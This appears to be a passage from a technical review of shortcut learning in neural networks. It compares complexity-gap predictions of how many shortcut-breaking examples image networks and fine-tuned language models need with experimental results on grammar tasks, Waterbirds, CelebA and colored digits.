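The complexity estimate comes from learning curves of the same kind of network whose behavior it is meant to predict. The definitions show how close the connection is. Let $\ell(t)$ be the loss of a single-feature network after $t$ examples. If the network really ignores the other features, it has the same loss on shuffled and unshuffled images. The cost of sending $n$ labels with the version trained on $t$ examples is then

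$$\int_0^t \left[\ell(s) - \ell(t)\right]ds + n\,\ell(t) \;=\; \int_0^t \ell(s)\,ds + (n-t)\,\ell(t)$$

As long as the loss keeps falling with more data, this is smallest at $t = n$. The envelope for a feature is therefore just the total area under its learning curve up to $n$, and the predicted transition is where the two areas are equal:

$$\int_0^n \ell_{\text{color}}(s)\,ds = \int_0^n \ell_{\text{digit}}(s)\,ds$$

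In the worked example, both areas reach 417 bits at 486 examples. The condition does not include a separate measurement of complexity. It predicts that a network given both features will switch once the digit-only network's accumulated loss is no longer higher than the color-only network's.

A cruder guess is that the network uses whichever feature currently predicts better. It would then switch where the curves themselves cross, which in the example is between 200 and 400 training examples. This guess requires no theory of compression, and its predictions would probably also correlate well with the observed transitions, since anything that slows learning of the digit delays both crossings. Marty and colleagues don't compare the two predictions. Doing so would require no new training runs, because both come from the same learning curves.

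A Bayesian learner's learning curve is connected to its free energy, because the loss on the next example is the increase in free energy from $n$ to $n+1$ examples. Watanabe's formula puts this increase at about $L + \lambda/n$, and summing the $\lambda/n$ terms recovers the $\lambda \ln n$ term in the free energy. But a network trained by gradient descent may have a learning curve of a different shape, so the experiment gives evidence about learning speed and only indirect evidence about the volume of parameter space that each rule occupies.

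Curves for separate features might not have predicted what happens when the features appear together, because one feature can interfere with the learning of another. *Complexity Matters* (2024) studies this in networks trained on artificial tasks with a core and a spurious feature. Once part of the network has learned the spurious feature, the gradient that teaches the rest of it the core feature shrinks, and this happens sooner when the spurious feature is simpler. Strong interference in the digit task should have made networks switch later than predicted. The reported results were close to the line, which suggests that interference wasn't strong, at least when each network trained until its loss stopped improving.

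Predicting the switch this way takes more work than finding it by experiment. To measure the digit's learning curve, the experimenters trained on images with shuffled colors, about half of which break the color rule. A developer who could do the same for photographs would already have plenty of shortcut-breaking examples. They would also have to train networks at many dataset sizes for each feature, whereas a single series of ordinary training runs would show when the network drops the shortcut. The method would save effort only if learning curves from a small network or an easy version of the task carried over to a larger network or the full task, and nobody seems to have tested that.

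A rule's complexity on this measure also depends on what the network has already learned. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data makes the robust rule less complex, because the network learns much of the necessary structure before labeled training begins. A count of the shortcut-breaking examples needed by a network trained from scratch could therefore be far too high for a pretrained one, including a fine-tuned language model.

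### Networks that use both features

Each candidate in the calculation uses only one feature, so the ideal compressor drops color completely at the transition. Real networks moved gradually from one feature to the other. Marty and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and list the use of disjoint features as a limitation of their framework.

A network can predict better by using both color and shape. In scenario A, color gives odds of 3 to 1 in favor of one label. If the digit is badly written and its shape gives odds of only 1.5 to 1 in favor of the other label, the best guess still follows the color. A network that combines the two correctly overrides the color only when the shape alone makes the other label more than 75% likely. So as the network gets better at reading digits, it relies on color for gradually fewer images, and there is no single point at which it drops the shortcut.

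A network takes longer to stop making the shortcut's mistakes when the minority is smaller. With a 5% minority, the color gives odds of 19 to 1, so the network must assign a digit more than 95% probability from its shape alone before it will predict against the color. With a 1% minority, that threshold rises to 99%. A single-feature comparison ignores this threshold, so for rare minorities it probably predicts too early a rise in worst-group accuracy. The intended solution can be the better single rule well before a network that combines both cues stops making the shortcut's mistakes on hard images.

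Work on training dynamics also suggests that networks keep a shortcut they have learned. *Complexity Matters* argues that learned spurious features must persist even after a network has learned the core features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* found the same in its experiments, and its theory implies that a network doesn't always learn the spurious feature and the signal in separate phases. A network that has crossed the threshold may therefore still contain the shortcut, with the intended rule outweighing it on most images.

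The comparison also omits a candidate that keeps the color rule and memorises the exceptions. This probably matters little in scenario A, because the experimenters assigned images to environments at random, and storing arbitrary exceptions takes about as many bits as encoding the errors made without storing them.

### When more data makes things worse

In scenario B, more data moves the network away from the intended solution. The two environments are equally common, so color alone predicts nothing. The digit correctly predicts 85% of the labels, because the experimenters flipped the other 15%. They colored the images after flipping the labels, so the color matches the recorded label even when that label is wrong. A network that uses the watermarks together with color can therefore predict every training label, including the flipped ones.

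The digit rule loses $H(0.15)$, or 0.61 bits per label, and the watermark rule can in principle lose nothing. With a complexity gap of $\Delta K$ bits between them, the digit rule stays ahead only up to

$$n = \frac{\Delta K}{0.61}$$

A gap of 4,400 bits corresponds to about 7,200 images. The trained networks behaved this way, relying on the digit most at intermediate dataset sizes and then shifting to the watermark at larger ones. The watermark rule would be useless in a new environment with unfamiliar watermarks.

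There is no critical count because no training image breaks the watermark rule. Collecting more images from the same two environments only increases the watermark rule's advantage. If a dataset contains both a color shortcut and environment-specific watermarks, the network relies mainly on the digit only at intermediate dataset sizes, above the size where the digit rule overtakes the color rule and below the size where the watermark rule overtakes the digit rule. With few enough watermark patterns, this range could vanish, and the network would never rely mainly on the digit.

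Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can act as regularisation, because with less data the complex rule isn't worth learning. Their experiment supports this for the digit task, but the policy would be awkward to follow because the limit depends on a complexity gap that a developer can't easily measure. A smaller dataset also makes the digit reader less accurate. Improving the labels helps more, since reducing the flipped labels from 15% to 1% with the same complexity gap raises the limit from 7,200 images to about 54,000. With no flipped labels, the digit rule is perfect as well as simpler, and the limit disappears.

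Another remedy is to collect images from more environments. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, describe an "exception tax", the extra code length that a rule relying on unstable correlations accumulates as environments become more varied. A rule that holds everywhere doesn't accumulate this extra length. They predict a threshold beyond which the stable rule dominates, and leave this for others to test.

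In the watermark task, each new environment would bring its own bank of patterns to memorise, so the complexity of the watermark rule would grow roughly in proportion to the number of environments. The limit on total images would rise at about the same rate. But if each environment contributed as many images as before, the dataset would grow as fast as the limit, and the network would be no further from the switch. Whether the network switches depends roughly on the number of images per environment, so twenty environments with 500 images each should be safer than two with 5,000 each.

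### Estimating the learning coefficient by sampling

Singular learning theory has a measure of complexity, $\lambda$, that doesn't come from learning curves. *The Local Learning Coefficient* describes how to estimate it for a trained network. Computing $\lambda$ from the volume formula would require finding the volume of a region in millions of dimensions, so the method instead takes random steps around the trained parameters $w^*$ and records how much the loss rises.

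The steps draw settings $w$ from the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\ln n}$$

The first term favors settings with low loss. The second keeps the sampler near $w^*$, with a strength $\gamma$ that the experimenter chooses. The factor $\beta$ weakens the pull of the data so that the sampler explores a wider area. The estimate is

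$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\overline{L_n(w)} - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

where the bar is the average over the sampled settings. For a bowl-shaped loss, each parameter adds $1/(2n\beta)$ to the average if $\gamma$ is small, so $d$ parameters give $\hat\lambda = d/2$, as they should.

With 10,000 examples, $n\beta$ is about 1,086. If the trained network's loss is 0.010 nats and the average loss across the sampled settings is 0.060 nats, the complexity estimate is about 54. A complexity gap of 50 between two solutions means that the loss rises 0.046 nats more for the more complex one.

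For large networks, the method uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step is an ordinary training step on a small batch of data, plus a pull towards $w^*$ and some random noise. It takes about as much computation as a normal training step, so estimating $\lambda$ for two trained networks takes much less computation than producing two learning curves.

The estimates were accurate in linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the true values are known from theory. For a ResNet18, a standard image network, the true value is unknown, so *The Local Learning Coefficient* only compares estimates with one another. A higher learning rate, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy, usually with training loss near zero at every setting. So the estimate can distinguish between solutions that fit the training data equally well, which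 is necessary for comparing an intended solution with a memorised shortcut. But these results also mean that the complexity gap between two rules can change with the training settings.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* independently checks the coefficient estimates on larger models. It compressed Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and measured how far each could be compressed before its loss rose by a set amount. One method was to store the weights less precisely. Models with higher estimated coefficients were generally harder to compress, and over much of training the relation between the estimate and compressibility in bits was close to linear. This supports using the estimates to rank models, but it doesn't confirm their absolute size, because a linear relation can have any slope.

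No published study seems to have used an estimated learning coefficient to predict how many shortcut-breaking examples a network needs to abandon a shortcut. One difficulty is that the estimator assumes $w^*$ is a local minimum of the loss. A network that still relies on a shortcut often isn't at one, because further training would reduce its loss on the exceptions. The sampler can then find weights with lower loss than $w^*$, which makes the estimate too low or even negative. Chen and colleagues also couldn't tune the sampler to each solution beforehand, because they couldn't tell which one training would visit.

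An experimenter could avoid this by using the shuffling method to train the shortcut network on data where only the shortcut carries information, so that the network reaches a proper minimum. But $\lambda$ depends on the data distribution as well as the parameters, so the experimenter would be estimating it for a different dataset from the one in which the two rules compete.

We can partly test the prediction even if the absolute estimates of the complexity gap are unreliable. If they are off by a constant factor, one observed threshold is enough to find that factor, and the corrected gap can then be used to predict the threshold for a different task or a larger network. The digit task with watermarks would suit this test well, because the size of the pattern bank changes the complexity gap in known steps and the transitions have already been observed.

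## How many shortcut-breaking examples do fine-tuned language models need?

Marty and colleagues trained small networks from random weights. Developers of language models usually start with a model already trained on a large body of general text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset for one task. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, measured how many shortcut-breaking examples such models need during fine-tuning. They also predicted which tasks would need the most using prequential coding, which measures a rule's complexity by how quickly a network learns it.

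### Thresholds in twenty grammar tasks

The models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The intended solution was one of three English grammar rules, such as subject-verb agreement. Lovering and colleagues generated the sentences from templates and built in a shortcut, such as sentence length, tense or the presence of certain words. In one agreement task, the noun just before the verb was singular in every grammatical sentence. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" breaks that shortcut, because "lawyer" is singular but the sentence is ungrammatical. With variants, there were 20 pairs of intended rule and shortcut.

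Each training set started with 2,000 sentences, half grammatical with the shortcut feature and half ungrammatical without it. Lovering and colleagues introduced shortcut-breaking sentences at rates from 0 to 50%, with three random seeds for each rate. The counts below assume that these sentences replaced existing ones, as they did in the paper's synthetic experiments.

| Rate | Shortcut-breaking sentences | Calibrated shortcut's total loss, bits |
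|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 21 |
| 1% | 20 | 142 |
| 5% | 100 | 476 |
| 10% | 200 | 752 |
| 20% | 400 | 1,102 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,377 |

The losses in the last column follow from the design. A sentence without the shortcut feature is always ungrammatical, so a calibrated shortcut loses nothing on it and is uncertain only where the feature is present. At a rate $p$ in a dataset of $n$ examples, its total loss is

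$$n\,\frac{1+p}{2}\,H\!\left(\frac{2p}{1+p}\right)$$

Lovering and colleagues defined the threshold as the lowest tested rate at which a model's F-score exceeded 0.99. The F-score penalizes both rejecting grammatical sentences and accepting ungrammatical ones. The test set had 1,000 sentences with both features, 1,000 with neither and 1,000 with only the shortcut. An F-score above 0.99 allows only about 20 mistakes on this set, so even if they all fell in one group, accuracy on that group would be about 98%. This requirement is far stricter than the crossing point that Marty and colleagues used.

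The threshold is also a coarse measure. A model that needed 25 shortcut-breaking sentences and one that needed 95 would both get a threshold of 100, because no rate between 1% and 5% was tested.

### Does the ratio or the difference predict the threshold?

Lovering and colleagues measured each feature's code length in bits and, for each pair of features, compared the two lengths with the threshold. Four of the five models, BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2, are pretrained language models from 2018 and 2019. The fifth is an LSTM, which reads a sentence one word at a time, and only its GloVe word vectors were pretrained. The table gives the threshold's rank correlation first with the ratio of the shortcut's code length to the intended solution's, and then with the difference between the two lengths.

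| Model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.84 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.74 |
| GloVe | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.52 |

The negative signs mean that models needed fewer shortcut-breaking sentences when the intended rule was easier to learn relative to the shortcut. Where the intended rule was clearly easier, models used it even when the training data contained no shortcut-breaking sentences. The crossover theory also predicts this, because if both rules fit every training example and the intended rule is less complex, a model needs no extra evidence to choose it.

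The theory, though, uses the difference between the two complexities, not their ratio. Suppose the shortcut takes 10 bits and the intended solution 20 in one task, while in another they take 1,000 and 2,000. The ratio is the same, but the gaps are 10 and 1,000 bits. In a dataset of 2,000 sentences, a calibrated shortcut's loss exceeds the 10-bit gap after one shortcut-breaking sentence, but it takes about 330 to exceed the 1,000-bit gap.

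These experiments can't settle whether the difference or the ratio is the better measure. The difference did at least as well in four of the five models, but the margins were small. With only 20 tasks, an observed correlation of −0.82 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to −0.9. When Lovering and colleagues replaced code length with the area under the validation loss curve, the ratio did slightly better for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Tasks with the same ratio but very different gaps would distinguish the two measures much more clearly.

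The strength of the correlation also depends on which outcome is used. Lovering and colleagues also correlate the ratio with the F-score averaged over test results, which doesn't depend on a cutoff. For GPT-2 the strength of the correlation rises to 0.73, so the coarse threshold may have hidden part of the relation. For the GloVe network it falls to 0.14. That network needed a rate of 50% on most tasks regardless of the ratio, and it could learn the intended rule on its own in only 11 of the 20 tasks.

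A rank correlation also doesn't show how many examples a model needs, but we can calculate a prediction for BERT. The code lengths of the 20 intended rules ran from 93 to 443 bits. By the table of losses above, 20 shortcut-breaking sentences outweigh up to 142 bits and 100 outweigh up to 476. If the code lengths refer to about 2,000 labels, an ideal compressor would therefore adopt three of the intended rules by the 1% rate and the other 17 by the 5% rate, or sooner where the shortcut takes many bits to learn. BERT learned all 20 at some tested rate, but so would a model that needed ten times as many examples as predicted in most of these tasks.

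### A check in kilobits

The paper's synthetic task allows a more direct check, because the shortcut and the intended solution are easier to separate. Each input was a sequence of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the shortcut was the presence of the number 2. An LSTM trained from scratch on 200,000 sequences had to learn one of four intended features. The table gives their code lengths in kilobits. The last column comes from an earlier paper with a very similar setup, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*

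| Intended feature | Lovering and colleagues | Jha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| It begins with a duplicate | 176 | 80 |
| It has an adjacent duplicate anywhere | 242 | 250 |
| Its first and last numbers are equal | 398 | 120 |

When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, the network made no errors once shortcut-breaking examples were included at a rate of 0.1% (200 examples). When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers match, Lovering and colleagues report that the network failed to learn that this feature alone determines the label, even with large amounts of evidence.

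At the highest rate, 50%, the training data has 50,000 sequences with both features, 50,000 with neither and 100,000 with only the 2. Of the 150,000 that contain a 2, one-third have the label 1. A calibrated shortcut loses $H(1/3)$, or 0.918 bits, on each of them, for a total of about 138 kilobits. Learning to spot the 2 adds only about 0.4 kilobits. Since the first-last feature takes 398 kilobits, a learner that minimised description length would keep the shortcut and save about 260 kilobits, which agrees with the reported failure.

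The prediction is harder to reconcile with the results for the other two features. At 176 and 242 kilobits, both are also above 138, and in this design the calibrated shortcut's loss never exceeds about 139 kilobits, whatever the rate. A higher rate leaves fewer sequences with both the shortcut and the target feature, so the label becomes easier to guess again. The ideal learner would therefore keep the shortcut for these two features at every rate. But Lovering and colleagues describe performance on the harder features as lagging until the evidence is quite strong, which suggests that the networks did eventually improve on some of them.

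The reported code lengths are probably too high. Sending 200,000 yes-or-no labels at one bit each takes 200 kilobits without any learning, yet two of the reported figures exceed that. Lovering and colleagues attribute the excess to overfitting. Networks trained on the small early blocks made confident predictions about the next block that were often wrong, and each confident mistake took many bits to correct. Assigning equal probability to both labels until the network had learned something useful would bring the code length down to about 200 kilobits at most, and perhaps below 138.

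Each figure is also the length of a whole code, which includes any loss left after learning as well as the complexity of the rule. Whole codes can be compared at a single dataset size if both refer to the same data. But the 398 kilobits come from a separate set of sequences divided between two groups, not from the mixture that the network trained on. Measuring the same feature a second way, on sequences without a 2, gave 607 kilobits.

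The answer changes if we use Jha and colleagues' figures instead. At 120 kilobits, the first-last feature should win at a rate of about 24%, and at 80 kilobits, the initial duplicate should win at about 11%. The two papers also differ on which feature is hardest. Because the agreement depends on which of two similar measurements we use, it is weak evidence for the theory.

It also isn't clear that the networks failed in the way the check assumes. A learner that looked only for the 2 couldn't tell sequences with both features from sequences with only the 2, so it couldn't classify both kinds correctly. Yet Lovering and colleagues say that all their networks eventually did well on sequences with both features. The networks were weak on sequences that had the intended feature without the 2, and the training data contained none of those. The rule "a 2 is present and the first and last numbers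 match" fits every training example, so a network could learn to compare the two numbers and still fail this test.

### Two kinds of counterexample

Jha and colleagues separately varied the number of each kind of shortcut-breaking example. One kind contains the 2 without the intended feature and is labeled 0, and the other contains the intended feature without the 2 and is labeled 1. Starting from 200,000 sequences that had both features or neither, they added between 0 and 100,000 examples of each kind, in every combination, and trained 1,191 networks.

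For the adjacent-duplicate feature, neither kind of example could replace the other. When training included only 0 or 10 sequences with a duplicate but no 2, adding up to 100,000 examples of the other kind didn't improve accuracy on such sequences. A critical count is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of example. This limits developers, because examples with the shortcut but not the feature are often easy to produce, while examples with the feature but not the shortcut are often hard. If a model assumes that two sentences sharing most of their words mean the same thing, templates can easily supply pairs with shared words and different meanings. Pairs with the same meaning and few shared words probably need a human writer.

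The networks learned that the easy feature, the presence of a 1, determines the label even when training included only 10 sequences with a 2 but no 1, or one for every 10,000 sequences with both.

For the harder features, the kilobit calculation can be repeated with the paper's own code lengths. If $w$ examples contain a 2 but lack the intended feature, and there are none of the other kind, the calibrated shortcut's loss is

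$$(100{,}000 + w)\,H\!\left(\frac{w}{100{,}000+w}\right)$$

This reaches 80 kilobits at about 20,800 added examples, 120 at about 39,500 and 250 at about 160,000. An ideal compressor would therefore adopt the first two features within the tested range, but not adjacent duplicates. The networks seem to have adopted all three. They reached perfect accuracy on sequences containing a 2 within that range, even for adjacent duplicates, when averaged over all amounts of the second kind of example. The prediction of 160,000 for adjacent duplicates therefore appears too high, perhaps again because the code length is inflated.

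Adding a small number of counterexamples sometimes lowered accuracy on some sequences. As Jha and colleagues added up to about 2,000 sequences with a duplicate but no 2, accuracy rose on sequences with the intended feature and fell or stayed flat on those without it. The networks seemed to be replacing "no 2 means 0" with "no 2 means 1", another rule that ignores the intended feature. Accuracy rose in all four groups only with more examples. Comparing one shortcut with one intended solution leaves out such intermediate rules, which could delay the switch away from the shortcut.

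### Ten to a hundred examples for RoBERTa

Pretrained models can need far fewer shortcut-breaking examples. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on 20 tasks where a grammatical feature and a surface feature both predicted the label. In one task, every sentence with an irregular past-tense verb was also in title case. They replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with examples where only the grammatical feature gave the right label. They describe 0.1% as 10 examples out of 10,000, so the three levels are about 10, 30 and 100 examples. Unlike Lovering and colleagues, they included both kinds of counterexample, and they tested the models on sentences from new templates.

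The models switched fairly sharply from surface to grammatical rules, and the point at which they switched depended on how much text they had seen in pretraining. The last column of the table below gives the complexity gap that each switch would imply if the shortcut were calibrated and the intended solution were perfect.

| Words of pretraining | Examples at the switch | Implied complexity gap |
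|---|---|---|
| 1 million | not complete at 100 | above 808 bits |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 30 and 100 | 295 to 808 bits |
| 1 billion | between 10 and 30 | 114 to 295 bits |
| About 30 billion | partly switched with none | near zero |

These gaps are in the same range as the 93 to 443 bits that Lovering and colleagues measured for BERT's intended rules. The agreement is encouraging because the tasks were different and neither group set out to match the other. But the gaps in the table come from the observed switches, so they aren't predictions. Testing them would require measuring code lengths for the same RoBERTa models before fine-tuning.

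The table also averages over tasks with very different results. Most models used the grammatical feature rather than sentence length even without counterexamples. Capitalisation was much harder to displace. In the task with irregular verbs and title case, the model pretrained on 30 billion words needed 10 examples, while those pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion needed 100. So the number of shortcut-breaking examples needed depends on the shortcut, even for a single model and dataset size.

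The models with less pretraining could usually detect the grammatical features when no competing feature was present. Warstadt and colleagues checked this with separate tasks and dropped the models that failed. A model that can learn the intended solution may therefore still use the shortcut, so a predictor has to compare the two.

### Is it the count or the fraction?

Warstadt and colleagues used only one dataset size, so their results are equally consistent with a threshold of 30 examples and one of 0.3% of the dataset. Jha and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their figure of about 2,000 examples, or 1%. When labels are clean and the shortcut is calibrated, the theory supports a fixed number of examples rather than a fixed percentage.

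In preliminary experiments with a newer language model, Qwen3-1.7B, counterexamples were added to training data in which two features had always agreed. Which feature the model followed again depended on the number of counterexamples, not their fraction of the data. An AI system did most of this work with limited checking, so the result needs replication.

The same experiments gave each of 37 text features a "strength", similar to a chess rating. The difference between two strengths predicted which feature a fine-tuned model would follow in 92% of held-out pairs. It also gave some indication of when counterexamples would fail. Training on a whole extra group of texts in which the features disagreed usually made the model follow the weaker feature, but not when the difference in strength was above about 12.7 nats. This difference measures how confidently the model follows one feature over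 the other on conflicting texts, so it can't be used as the complexity gap in the free energy formula. The strengths also come from fine-tuning the model on many pairs of features, whereas a code length can be measured for one feature at a time.

### Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates an answer and receives a score instead of a correct label. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated Lovering and colleagues' test with reinforcement learning. GPT-2 continued film reviews, and a second model scored the sentiment of the text. GPT-2 earned a high reward for positive text if the prompt contained the intended feature, and for negative text otherwise. In one task, the intended feature was a rating of at least 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt,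 and the shortcut was the word "review" after the rating.

The order of the thresholds again followed relative complexity. The dataset had 24,576 prompts, which gives the counts below.

| Task | Gap between code lengths | Rate needed for high reward | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Film" or "movie" | 61 | 1% | 246 |
| Rating | 90 | 5% | 1,229 |
| Even or odd number of spaces | 736 | 50% | 12,288 |

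If this were ordinary classification and the gaps were in bits, a calibrated shortcut would lose to the intended solution after about 5 counterexamples in the first task and 8 in the second. The observed counts are roughly 50 and 150 times higher. Part of the excess could come from the wide spacing of the tested rates, since the true threshold may lie well below the lowest rate that worked. Reinforcement learning might also be expected to need more counterexamples, because the reward here lies between 0 and 1 and a mistake can reduce it by at most 1, whereas cross-entropy puts no limit on the loss from a confident mistake.

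The third count isn't really a critical count. Cruz and colleagues designed the number of spaces to be practically impossible for the model to detect. At a rate of 50%, three-quarters of the prompts lack the intended feature, so a model that always writes negative text gives the rewarded response to three-quarters of them. GPT-2 seems to have learned to do this, because its reward on prompts with both features dropped sharply. A threshold based only on the shortcut-breaking prompts would count this as a success, even though GPT-2 had stopped using the shortcut without learning the intended solution.

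## How does worst-group accuracy change with the number of minority examples?

The language-model experiments looked for the lowest rate of shortcut-breaking sentences at which a model passed a fixed test. Studies of standard image benchmarks usually report the accuracy itself, which shows how sharply it changes and where. Worst-group accuracy should stay low and then rise steeply over a narrow range of minority counts if the network switches from one rule to another, but rise steadily if the network learns a little more about the minority from each new example. Only the shape of the change can be compared with the theory, because none of the studies measured a complexity gap, which the free energy formula needs to give a number.

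### Colored digits

Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, varied the strength of a color shortcut in pictures of handwritten digits. They sorted the ten digits into five classes (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on), assigned each class a color, and trained a small convolutional network to name the class. The test images had random colors. The share of training digits with their class's color started at 20%, which means no correlation when there are five colors. Worst-group accuracy fell as this share rose.

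When 99.5% of the training digits had their class's color, standard training gave 0.0% worst-group accuracy and 20.1% average accuracy over three runs. A network that used only color would classify 20% of the test images correctly, so these networks had learned almost nothing except the shortcut.

The digits come from MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, so at most 300 broke the shortcut, or about 15 for each of the 20 wrong pairings of class and color. Much higher worst-group accuracy was still possible with this data. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced alongside Waterbirds, puts most of the training weight on whichever group has the highest loss, and it reached 78.5% on the worst group.

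A calibrated color rule would have a total loss of about 2,300 nats on 60,000 such images, enough to outweigh a complexity gap of about 210. The complexity gap between the digit rule and the color rule may be larger than that, or the digit rule may have fitted the training data worse than the color rule, since color is wrong on only 0.5% of the images.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* also compares stronger and weaker correlations. Networks tended to have higher average accuracy across groups when the correlation was weaker and only one group was small than when it was stronger and two groups were small. Because both the correlation strength and the number of small groups changed, the comparison can't separate their effects.

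### Waterbirds and CelebA

CelebA has far more minority examples than the 240 in Waterbirds. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) gives the training counts:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |

Zhang and colleagues report that standard training reaches a worst-group accuracy of only 47.7% on CelebA, compared with 62.6% on Waterbirds, even though CelebA has more minority examples. The number of minority examples doesn't predict which of these benchmarks is harder, and there is no reason to expect it to, since their complexity gaps may be very different.

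Gender in CelebA isn't quite a shortcut in the Waterbirds sense. Only 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so the best guess from gender alone is always "not blond". Gender becomes useful when combined with the hair. The odds of being blond are about 15 times higher for a woman than for a man, so a network that combines the two cues correctly needs about 15 times stronger evidence from the hair to call a man blond than to call a woman blond. It can therefore recognise blond hair quite well and still get many blond men wrong.

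Results on Waterbirds vary a lot between studies. Standard training reached 72.6% accuracy on the worst group in Bayat and colleagues' experiments and 57.3% in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, which reports a single run. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) reports 34.4% for one of the minority groups. A curve combining results from different papers would therefore mostly show differences in training, so a useful sweep has to come from one study that changes only the number of minority examples.

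*Enhancing Intrinsic Features for Debiasing via Investigating Class-Discerning Common Attributes* (2024) includes a sweep over versions of Waterbirds in which 0.5% to 5% of the training images break the shortcut. The counts in the table are calculated on the assumption that each version keeps the usual 4,795 training images. The last column gives the largest complexity gap that the shortcut-breaking images could outweigh if the shortcut were calibrated and the intended solution were perfect.

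| Share that breaks the shortcut | Count | Test accuracy, standard training | Largest gap outweighed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24 | 57.4% | 18 |
| 1% | 48 | 58.1% | 32 |
| 2% | 96 | 61.0% | 56 |
| 5% | 240 | 64.1% | 112 |

Using ten times as many shortcut-breaking images raised accuracy by only 6.7 points. This accuracy isn't for the worst of the four groups, but a complete switch from relying on the background to relying on the bird would add tens of points to any measure that gives the minority a fair weight. If the complexity gap were between 18 and 112, the predicted switch would fall within the tested range, but there is no sign of one. The gap could also be above 112, in which case the network would still be below its threshold at 5%.

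### Does a power law fit better?

A power law can describe those four accuracies fairly well. A curve through the first and last points has an error proportional to $m^{-0.075}$, where $m$ is the number of shortcut-breaking images, and it misses the two middle points by 1.5 and 0.5 percentage points. With an exponent that small, halving the error would take about 10,000 times as many images, which is too far to extrapolate this curve. A threshold just beyond 5% would not show up in these data.

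Rolf and colleagues tested their power law on five datasets with many more training runs. For each dataset, they fixed the total size and varied one group's share from 0 to 100%, then added runs with different totals. One task used 10,000 small pictures of birds, horses, cars and planes, and the network had to tell whether the subject moves by air or on land. The two groups were animals and vehicles. Under the fitted power law, the error on animals falls from about 20% with 500 animal pictures to 14% with 1,000, 10% with 2,000 and 5% with 10,000.

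The fitted exponents for the two groups were 0.47 and 0.54. Exponents near one-half are common when error comes mainly from sampling noise. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between a class's worst-group loss and its average loss, and one term in the bound also shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the group's size.

This is good evidence for steady improvement, but the theory doesn't predict a switch in this setting. Rolf and colleagues balanced the labels within each group, so knowing that a picture shows an animal doesn't help predict its label, and there is no shortcut to abandon. They also applied the power law to this task only where each group had at least 500 pictures. The critical counts calculated earlier for a complexity gap of 50 were mostly between 50 and 400, so even a sharp threshold could have fallen below the fitted range.

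Power laws can also be unreliable when used for prediction. Rolf and colleagues fitted theirs to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews, half of history books and half of fantasy, and used it to choose the mix for a new dataset of 40,000 reviews. Across ten different pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82%.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) had similar trouble with the same formula in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* and used straight lines instead. They fine-tuned networks on chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, varying a group's share of a fixed total from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, with nine runs at each setting. When they fitted the power law to men and women in the X-ray data, one parameter came out at 278 with a standard deviation of 647. Some groups didn't improve at all as their share grew, so there was no trend to fit.

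They also checked for thresholds by measuring the slope of the loss near the two ends of the range, where one group is rare, and found it was about twice the slope over the whole range. If a group's entire improvement came between 0% and 10%, that ratio would be about 11, so most of the change must have been more gradual. But again, these were mostly groups such as older and younger patients, neither of which breaks a correlation. The networks had also already trained on a random sample that included both groups, so even when a group's share in fine-tuning was 0%, the network had seen it before.

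### How a sudden switch can look gradual

Several things can make an abrupt switch look like a smooth curve, and the simplest is averaging over runs. Suppose worst-group accuracy is 5% before the switch and 90% after it, and the critical count varies between runs with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 50. The average accuracy would be 7% at 100 examples, 18% at 150, 48% at 200, 77% at 250 and 88% at 300. Someone who saw only these averages might conclude that networks learn the intended solution gradually, even though every run switched abruptly.

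If the intermediate accuracy came from averaging networks that abandoned the shortcut with networks that didn't, accuracy would vary widely between runs. For example, if half the runs at 200 examples scored 5% and half scored 90%, the standard deviation would be 42.5 points. In the Waterbirds sweep, the reported spread never exceeded 1.0 point. In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, four runs on CIFAR-10 with a shortcut correlation of 0.95 differed by only 2.3 points around their mean of 58.5%. These runs agree too closely for averaging to explain the intermediate accuracy in either study.

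Differences in difficulty between test images could explain a gradual rise in average worst-group accuracy, because accuracy would then rise gradually within each run too. The network might need only 20 shortcut-breaking training examples to classify a waterbird with a distinctive bill correctly, but 2,000 for a blurred one. If the test images' thresholds were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between those values, each doubling of the number of examples in that range would add about 15 percentage points, and every run would show the same rise.

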